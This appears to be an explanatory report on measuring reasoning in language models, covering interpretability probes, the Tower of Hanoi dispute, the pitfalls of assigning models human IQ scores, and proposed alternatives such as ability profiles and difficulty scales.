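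| Method | What researchers do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple program to read something, such as a position, from the activity | The activity contains the information, but the model may not use it |
| Ablation | Remove part of the activity | The answer depends on that part, but its role may be unclear |
| Patching | Copy activity from one problem into another | The copied activity steers the answer, if the answer shifts to match |

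*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods to study spatial reasoning in small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. In one task, they followed a list of moves and gave the final position. For instance, starting from (0, 0), two steps right, three up and one left lead to (1, 3).

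The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B got 62% of these problems right in English. A probe of its middle layers accounted for about 40% of the variation in the true positions, so the model had at least a rough record of where the moves led. When the researchers patched in activity that corresponded to a different position, the model's answers shifted towards that position, most strongly for patches in layers 14 to 18. This is good evidence that the model computed a position along the way and used it to answer. The experiment doesn't show how the model combined the individual moves. Many of the model's errors were arithmetic mistakes.

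The same models could hardly keep track of direction. When asked which way someone would face after a series of turns, none scored above 28%, and guessing among four directions would give 25%. Probes found almost no trace of the direction in any layer. An and colleagues report that removing spatial features cut accuracy on this task by 29%, but this result is hard to interpret. No model scored high enough to lose 29 percentage points, and a relative fall of 29% would leave even the best model at about 20%, below guessing.

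The models also had no single internal map for all the tasks. Different spatial tasks shared only 12% to 18% of the relevant features, and the spatial information faded in the final layers. An and colleagues conclude that such models have partial, task-specific representations of space. This conclusion applies to small models that can't write out steps before answering, so it is little evidence about large reasoning models.

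Mondorf and colleagues found signs of something more general in Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded the model's activity after it had read the examples for each of their 1,600 puzzles. Puzzles that required the same kind of action, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar activity, even when their rules and scenes differed. At the layer where this pattern was clearest, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 71.6%. The researchers didn't alter the activity, so they can't say whether the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

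Similar methods might show whether recall and reasoning are separate inside a model. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single "direction" distinguishes the two. This direction is a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, and the sum is high for reasoning questions and low for recall questions. Nabi tested this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. One direction sorted the questions with 99.75% accuracy, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the layer.

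A program using only the words in the questions could tell the two kinds apart with 96% accuracy. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the difference in the model's activity may reflect only the topic. Nabi also measured the activity at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, and did not intervene to test whether the direction affected the model's output.

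Nabi then examined a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A single direction still separated the questions, but it differed from the original one. Their similarity averaged about 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. So a direction found before this training isn't a reliable way to adjust the model's reasoning afterwards. A better test of whether recall and reasoning are separate would use questions that look alike but differ in whether the model has seen the answer, then disrupt one process to see whether the other still works.

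### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), started one of the best-known arguments about whether reasoning models reason. It tested models on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player must move one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

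Before the largest disc can move, all the discs above it have to go to the spare peg. The largest disc then moves once, and the others move again to go on top of it. If a stack takes *M* moves, a stack with one more disc takes 2*M* + 1. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. But the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs and soon fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

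*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections. The first was that the models ran out of space or deliberately cut their answers short. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the towers with more than 12 discs. But Lawsen's own figures show that the limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs. Deliberate shortening can't explain it either, because the models typically made illegal or wrong moves around move 40 of 255.

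Lawsen's second objection, that the original paper marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles, was correct. In the river puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, which can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The revised version leaves out these cases, and in it the models still mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 trips. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Hanoi with ten discs but went wrong by about the fourth river crossing. Two proposed explanations for this difference could both be true. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the river puzzle is rarer in training data, while Lawsen points out that finding the next move in Hanoi takes almost no searching.

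The third objection was about tools. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are common in training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps. They are right, but their reply also weakens their own conclusion. If the models already knew the algorithm, it is unsurprising that giving it to them didn't help, and their problem was following it for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

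Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for such mistakes. They suggest that the attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier words, is always slightly off, and that these small errors add up as the text gets longer until the model picks a wrong word. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

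where *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so these lengths could stand for four towers, each one disc taller than the last. Plotted against the number of discs, the result looks like a sudden collapse, although the model works in exactly the same way throughout.

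The full formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts, covering eight repetitive tasks and three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). It failed completely on one task, and a good fit doesn't prove the proposed cause. The formula also doesn't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. But the results show that a collapse in accuracy isn't enough to infer a collapse in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate than the other two, so the point of failure varies between models.

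*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a later system, built on language models, that completed more than a million steps of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. This was the achievement of the whole system, not of a model working alone. *LEAD* (2026) examines one way to keep errors from building up, in which the harness keeps track of progress, shows the model only the current position and asks for a single move.

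There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable on tall towers without tools. But the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can contribute to huge, exact projects when people guide them and software catches their mistakes.

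## Converting model scores into IQ

An IQ shows how a person's test result compares with other people's. Several websites now publish IQs for language models, some of them very high. In April 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* put that model above 99.96% of people. A model's IQ is based on the number of questions it answered correctly, which is easy to check, and on the assumption that this number means the same for a model as for a person, which is much harder to justify.

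### How a test score becomes an IQ

A raw score, such as 25 correct answers out of 35, means little by itself. To interpret it, the test's publisher gives the same questions to a norm sample, a group of people who represent the population. The publisher then works out how far the raw score lies from the group's average, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Statisticians call this distance *z*, and the formula is

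IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Suppose 2,000 adults take the test and get 20 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who gets 25 right is one standard deviation above the average, so their IQ is 115, higher than about 84% of people. If the publisher had instead tested university students, and they averaged 24 with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 25 would have meant an IQ of about 104.

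Publishers usually also adjust the raw scores so that the results follow a bell curve. An IQ is therefore essentially a rank, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

The IQ tests that psychologists use compare people with others of their own age, so a ten-year-old needs far fewer correct answers than a thirty-year-old to score 100. A model has no comparable age, so anyone who gives it an IQ has to decide which people to compare it with.

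### IQ 150 and the top of the scale

An IQ of 150 corresponds to a *z* of 3.33. The table shows how rare this and other scores are on the bell curve.

| IQ | *z* | Share of people above it | About one person in | Expected number in a norm sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 15.9% | 6 | 317 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 46 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 122 | 16 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 741 | 3 |
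| 150 | 3.33 | 0.04% | 2,300 | 1 |

A norm sample of 2,000 people would contain, on average, about one person with an IQ above 150, and would have a 42% chance of containing none. The publisher would have almost no data on which raw score should count as 150, and would have to assume that the bell curve keeps the same shape above the scores of nearly everyone in the sample.

Scores near a test's maximum are also imprecise. Mensa Norway's online *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles, each worth roughly three IQ points. Someone who would have scored 145 but misreads one puzzle gets 142, which moves them from the top one in 741 people to the top one in about 390. The test also can't measure any ability beyond what is needed to solve all its puzzles. Language models reached this limit early on some verbal tests. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, ChatGPT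 got the highest possible score on two parts of an IQ test, including general knowledge.

Mensa Norway's test has a maximum IQ of 145, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 must involve some further calculation. The figure comes from TrackingAI, a website that regularly gives models IQ tests. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), which appears to be an early post by the site's Maxim Lott, describes one such calculation. Thirteen correct answers corresponded to an IQ of 85, the test's minimum. To score weaker models, the post subtracted three points for each additional wrong answer, which put random guessing at 63.5.

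If TrackingAI extends the scale upwards in the same way, 35 correct answers would give 85 + 22 × 3 = 151. A score of 150 would then mean that almost all the answers were correct. That is impressive, but nobody has measured how many people could do as well. VentureBeat (2026) quotes a different ranking based on TrackingAI's results, in which GPT-5.4 Pro has 145, the highest score that the test reports.

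### TrackingAI's public and unpublished questions

Because the Mensa Norway puzzles are available online, Lott also wrote questions that he keeps unpublished. He used them to check the result of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that had solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, o1 kept a clear lead over other models on the unpublished questions.

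The two tests can give very different IQs. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that o3 had scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. The first score is higher than about 99% of people's scores, and the second is higher than about 86%. The table gives more results from that month.

| Model | Mensa Norway | Unpublished questions | Difference |
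|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | −31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | −9 |
| o1 Pro, puzzles as text | 122 | 107 | −15 |
| o1 Pro, puzzles as images | 86 | 97 | +11 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | −20 |

From the public test to the unpublished one, the models' score changes range from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 11. If the unpublished test were only harder, all the models would probably have lost a similar number of points. Some models may have seen the public puzzles in training, and the two tests may favour different skills. Chance could explain some of the variation too, but TrackingAI published no margins of error with these results. CryptoSlate criticised the site for not explaining properly how it converts scores into IQs. The unpublished questions have no norm sample, so nobody can say how many IQ points a person would lose by switching to them from the public test.

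ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that by July 2026 two versions of GPT-5.6, including Sol, had reached 136 on the unpublished questions. Claude Fable 5 had 130. Scores had risen by 20 points since o3, or about seven puzzles on the Mensa Norway scale. This is better evidence of progress than the record on the public test, because the unpublished questions are much less likely to have been in the models' training data. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 ranks above 99% of people, since that also depends on the conversion to IQ being right.

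CryptoSlate noted that o3's score of 136 exceeded the threshold for joining Mensa, but people can't join with a score from the online test. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes the online test as practice for a controlled test, and Mensa Norway invites people who score in the top 2% on that test to join.

### Differences in test conditions

Human norms apply only to people who took the test under the same conditions. Models usually take it under different conditions, some of which make it easier and some harder.

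A model's score can depend heavily on whether it receives the puzzles as images or text. In early 2024, GPT-4 did too badly on the Mensa Norway pictures to receive a score. *AIs ranked by IQ* reports that when GPT-4 was given verbal descriptions precise enough for a blind person to draw the puzzles, it solved 13 on average, enough for an IQ of 85. In April 2025, o1 Pro scored 36 points higher with text than with images. ETtoday found no such difference for GPT-5.6, so the newest models may no longer need text descriptions.

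Describing a puzzle in words can also solve part of it. In a simple puzzle, each row of a grid might repeat one shape. Someone looking at the picture has to work out that the pattern depends on shape rather than, say, the exact position of each figure. A description such as "circle, circle, circle" already separates the objects and identifies the relevant feature. The norms come from people who saw the pictures, so they don't apply directly to a verbal version.

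People get 25 minutes for the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles, or about 43 seconds each. With an hour, many would solve more, so the same number of correct answers would convert to a lower IQ. The time limit has no obvious equivalent for a model, which might write thousands of words of reasoning in 43 seconds on fast hardware and far fewer on slow hardware.

TrackingAI averages each model's seven most recent attempts, which reduces the effect of luck. If single attempts typically varied by 6 IQ points, an average of seven would vary by about 2.3. A model normally starts each attempt without any memory of earlier ones, whereas a person who took the same test seven times would remember some of the puzzles.

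But an average doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that always solves the same 28 puzzles and one that solves every puzzle four times out of five would have the same average. Google DeepMind recently introduced a test of consistency called Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple questions and varies them slightly to see whether models keep getting them right (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

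Tools can change what a test measures. A model that can run code might check thousands of possible rules against a puzzle, whereas people have to find the rule in their heads. One traditional subtest measures short-term memory by having people repeat a string of digits read aloud, but a model with the digits in its input only has to copy them. The rest of the harness can also affect scores. ARC Prize measured a 37-percentage-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses, so an IQ published without a description of the harness is hard to interpret.

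IQ norms assume that most test-takers haven't practised much. People who train on pattern puzzles get better at them without necessarily improving at other kinds of reasoning. A model may have trained on more of these puzzles than any person could solve in a lifetime, even if it has never seen the ones in the test.

### AI IQ's curves

The website AI IQ, which the entrepreneur Ryan Shea created, doesn't give models an IQ test at all. It converts their scores on existing AI benchmarks into IQs. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, it used twelve benchmarks in four groups: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Each group gets its own IQ, and the overall figure is the plain average:

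IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

GPT-5.5 came first with about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 131, ten points less than in the ranking based on TrackingAI's Mensa results. The lower score would put it in the top one in 52 people rather than the top one in 319.

AI IQ converts each benchmark score into an IQ using curves that Shea calibrated by hand, without a norm sample. It lowers the maximum IQ for benchmarks that seem easy or open to contamination. The resulting IQs depend heavily on these curves. Suppose two designers agree that a score of 20% on some benchmark should count as IQ 100 and that higher scores should count for more, but disagree about where the benchmark gets difficult. They could then assign different IQs to the same higher score.

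| Benchmark score | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 130 | 110 |
| 100% | 150 | 140 |

A model that scores 60% gets an IQ of 130 from curve A and 110 from curve B. The choice of curve can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose each designer applies their curve to two benchmarks and averages the resulting IQs. Model P scores 60% on both benchmarks, while model Q scores 20% on one and 100% on the other, so both models average 60% correct. Curve A gives P 130 and Q 125, but curve B gives P 110 and Q 120.

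With a norm sample, researchers could convert scores on an easy benchmark into IQ. This wouldn't work for a benchmark of research-level mathematics, such as FrontierMath, because almost everyone in a representative sample would score zero. The few exceptions would mostly be people who had studied mathematics for years, and an equally intelligent historian would fail. Scores on such a benchmark depend far more on training than IQ scores are supposed to.

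AI IQ gives a model an IQ only if it has results in at least two of the four groups, and it deliberately scores the model low where benchmarks are missing. This stops companies from raising a model's IQ by leaving out bad results, but it also means a model's IQ can rise just because someone has tested it on another benchmark.

The site makes an even bigger adjustment to its "EQ" score for emotional intelligence. A Claude model grades the answers on one of the tests behind that score, so Shea subtracts 200 rating points from all of Anthropic's models to offset possible favouritism. In chess, a 200-point difference means the stronger player can expect about three quarters of the points. Some correction for bias is sensible, but its size is a matter of judgement.

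VentureBeat quotes critics on X who complained that a single number hides how uneven models are and that AI IQ doesn't disclose enough about its curves. The site shows the shape of the curves but hasn't published the exact formulas or the underlying data. VentureBeat argues that a rough overall ranking is still more useful to buyers than dozens of separate tables. That is a fair defence of using AI IQ to rank models, but it doesn't justify placing them on the human bell curve. *AI Benchmarking Site Maps LLMs on a Human IQ Scale* points out that the site itself calls IQ a metaphor.

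### The general factor in people and models

Psychologists care about IQ because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even different ones. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now called *g*.

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles all correlate with one another at 0.49. A single factor that correlates at 0.7 with each test would account for these correlations, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Statisticians call the 0.7 a factor loading. Its square, 0.49, is the share of the variation in each test's scores that the factor explains. The rest comes from skills specific to that test and from chance.

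The calculation summarises the correlations but doesn't explain them. People might differ in one basic capacity that every test uses. Each test might instead use many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. Or abilities might strengthen one another as children grow up, as when better reading makes mathematics easier to learn. Psychologists still disagree about how much each of these contributes to the correlations.

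Language models' scores show a similar pattern. *metabench* (2024), an analysis of thousands of models, found a single common factor behind their results on six popular benchmarks. Epoch AI relies on the same pattern for its capabilities index, which gives each model one number estimated from its results on many benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The index's scale is arbitrary and involves no comparison with people, but its numbers are easy to mistake for IQs because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

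A common factor across models needn't have the same cause as *g*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that it might only reflect the models' size and the amount of data they trained on. Similarly, large libraries tend to have more books than small ones on chess, law and gardening, so a factor analysis of library collections would find a strong general factor that reflects only the size of the library.

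More training might produce a general ability that raises scores on every benchmark, or many separate skills at the same time. The correlations between benchmark scores would look the same either way, so they neither establish general reasoning nor rule it out. They may also be inflated, because many models on public leaderboards are variants of the same few originals and share their strengths and weaknesses.

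A general factor also cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. It describes how models differ, so a task that every model fails completely has no effect on the correlations. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but a factor analysis of them would have barely reflected this failure.

An overall IQ can also hide large differences between abilities. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which models were very good at verbal reasoning but had trouble with visual and numerical puzzles. A model with an IQ of 140 on verbal tests and 70 on visual ones would average 105, the same as a person who scored 105 on both, but the two would probably succeed and fail at quite different things.

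Transfer between skills would be better evidence of a shared cause than correlations are. If training a model on one kind of reasoning improved its performance on very different tasks, that would suggest both rely on a common ability. So far, the results for spatial training are mixed.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues explain the idea with a simple equation for the score on one question or subtest:

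*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here *X* is the observed score and ξ is the latent trait, an ability that can't be observed directly. The baseline α is the average score for test-takers with ξ = 0. The loading λ is how many points *X* rises when ξ rises by one, and ε is random error. If measurement invariance holds, people and models with the same ξ would have the same distribution of scores.

Suppose an IQ test consists of a vocabulary subtest and a pattern subtest, and ξ is reasoning ability, measured in standard deviations from the human average. For people, both subtests have a baseline of 10 and a loading of 4. For models, the pattern subtest has the same baseline and loading. But models have read so much that their vocabulary baseline is 18, and reasoning adds little to their vocabulary score, so the loading is only 1. The table leaves out random error.

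| Test-taker | Reasoning (ξ) | Vocabulary | Patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 | 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 | 28 |
| Model | 0 | 18 + 1 × 0 = 18 | 10 + 4 × 0 = 10 | 28 |

Both totals are 28, which corresponds to an IQ of 115 under the human norms. That is right for the person but too high for the model, which should have scored 100 because its reasoning is only at the human average. If a model misreads pictures, its baseline on visual puzzles may instead be so low that the test underestimates its reasoning.

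Researchers check for invariance by giving the test to many members of both groups and estimating α and λ in each. If only the loadings match, they can compare differences within each group, but not the average levels of the two groups. Checking invariance for language models is hard because, as Sühr and colleagues note, there is no agreed population of models to sample from. It is unclear whether thousands of variants of one model should count as thousands of test-takers. It is also unclear whether a single model should count as an individual or, because its answers vary from run to run, as a population.

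Sühr and colleagues took the second approach with a personality test, which they gave to GPT-4 one hundred times. One item asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

The result suggests that the item didn't measure the same thing in GPT-4 as in people. But this is only one item from a personality test, given to an old model, and the researchers had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The study therefore shows how to check for invariance but provides little evidence about IQ tests. The bigger problem with IQ tests is that TrackingAI and AI IQ assign human IQs to models without this check.

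Even comparisons between two models can run into this problem. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. In an average over all the questions in these two subjects, a ten-point improvement in law would raise the score by 8.5 points, but the same improvement in chemistry would raise it by only 1.5. A company could raise its model's score considerably by training it on law, though nobody would say this made the model more intelligent in general.

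### The case for and against human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to models. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

Part of their argument is that a human test score is useful because researchers have established what else it predicts. People who pass the bar exam, for example, can normally be trusted not to invent court cases. GPT-4 also passed the exam, but a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up.

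IQ scores also poorly predict how models perform on other tests. A person with an IQ of 141 could almost certainly count the coloured blocks in a BedBench object, as nearly all the volunteers did. Gemini 3.1 Pro has that IQ in the ranking based on TrackingAI's results, yet it failed on more than nine in ten of the objects. GPT-5.5 had the highest IQ on AI IQ in May 2026 but scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and its harness only partly explains the low score.

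Tests of attitudes have done even worse. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks, such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and models that scored as more sexist or racist sometimes showed less sexism or racism in the tasks. The models' answers also became much less consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

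This finding applies only partly to IQ tests. On a questionnaire about attitudes, a model can give acceptable answers that have little to do with how it behaves. But a puzzle has a right answer, so a model that solves it has at least shown that it can solve that puzzle under those conditions.

The main reply to Sühr and colleagues is that researchers can compare people and models on the same task without assuming that both have the same underlying trait. If most people solve a puzzle and a model doesn't, their performance differs, whatever the explanation. A model that solves 30 of 35 puzzles has done better than a person who solves 20, and anyone who needs such puzzles solved has good reason to prefer the model. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be valuable, but they object to turning the results into claims about intelligence or expecting them to hold for other tasks.

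The reply is convincing, so tests borrowed from psychology are still useful. Spatial-IQ took its box-counting task from a children's intelligence test, and the result would have been just as informative under another name. But solving as many puzzles as a person with an IQ of 136 doesn't show that a model has an IQ of 136, because having that IQ implies much more about what the model can do on other tasks.

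The same caution applies to low scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that excellent results on an IQ test don't justify assumptions about broad ability, and that an obvious mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A model with an IQ of 70 on some test may have scored poorly because of the format, as GPT-4 did when it had to read the puzzles from pictures.

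The statistical methods behind human IQs could still be useful for testing models without converting their scores into IQs. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want to use these methods to measure traits that matter in AI systems, such as how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer. Sühr and colleagues likewise call for new tests built around the ways models actually differ. Developers of such tests would have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training data or instructions and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts.

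## Ability profiles and difficulty scales as alternatives to IQ

Researchers have proposed several ways to score language models without giving them an IQ, though some of the resulting numbers look like IQs. One awards points for ten human mental abilities, and another would compare models with a representative sample of people. ADeLe estimates how demanding a question a model can handle, and the Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a common scale.

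### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

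Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
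| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, so speed counts as much as reasoning. Of these abilities, on-the-spot reasoning is the closest to general reasoning, because it covers deduction, finding rules, planning and working out what other people believe. GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 on it is therefore more informative about general reasoning than its total score, which also depends on things like hearing and reaction time.

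GPT-5's total of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points that a well-educated adult is supposed to earn, not that it outperforms 57% of people. The framework lists tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available. Two assessors could choose different tests and reach different scores.

An average can also hide a complete failure. If model A scores 90% on all ten abilities, and model B scores 100% on nine but zero on storing new memories, both average 90%, even though B would remember nothing from one conversation to the next.

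Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter averages to deal with this. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Model A would keep its 90%, and model B would fall to zero. More generally, Fourati uses the formula

average = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

where the *s* values are the ten scores. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores count for more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

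A single zero would reduce many of the stricter averages to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing its zero with 1% would give about 39%, so the result depends heavily on a difference that no test could reliably detect. Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support for the stricter averages, because those puzzles don't test long-term memory, where GPT-5 got its zero. The simplest alternative to averaging is to read all ten scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues publish.

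*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the list of abilities is fixed in advance, so a company can't pass by picking the ones its model is good at. Another limitation, more important for general reasoning, is that breadth here means covering ten areas, not coping with new conditions within them. A model could in principle do well in all ten by practising familiar kinds of task.

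In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reasoning score, at least, is probably out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, criticise earlier proposals, including the AGI score, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

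They propose to measure the faculties in three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept private, and outsiders should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

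A score of 80 for reasoning would mean that the system did better than 80% of the sample, which is much easier to interpret than an AGI score of 57%. It is also closer to an IQ, which is essentially a rank, but each system would get ten separate ranks, and people and systems would take the tests under the same conditions.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to perform well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to correlate positively, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would meet it.

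The framework tests the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model therefore depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They argue that testing the model alone is becoming impractical, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work.

The paper reports no human data, and the three profiles it shows are of imaginary systems. When Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000, with results due on 1 June. The framework was then still a plan, and some of the tests it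 needed did not exist.

### How ADeLe rates a question

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts by rating the test questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and tested 15 models on them.

Each question gets a rating on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two measure what makes a question harder without demanding more ability. "Atypicality" is how unusual the question is, and "volume" is how much work it contains. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question have a high volume but need no more skill with numbers than one sum does. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

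For each scale, a written guide describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three sample questions for each level. GPT-4o reads the guide and a test question, then assigns the question a level. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

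To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases, with three people rating each one, and met to settle their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The scales also relate difficulty to people through a rule of thumb that roughly one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on the share of people who reach each stage of education, and extended it to all the scales without testing it on people. It needs testing because most schoolchildren pass the Sally–Anne test, while the rule implies that only one person in 1,000 would. An ability of 4 therefore doesn't put a model in the top 0.1% of people.

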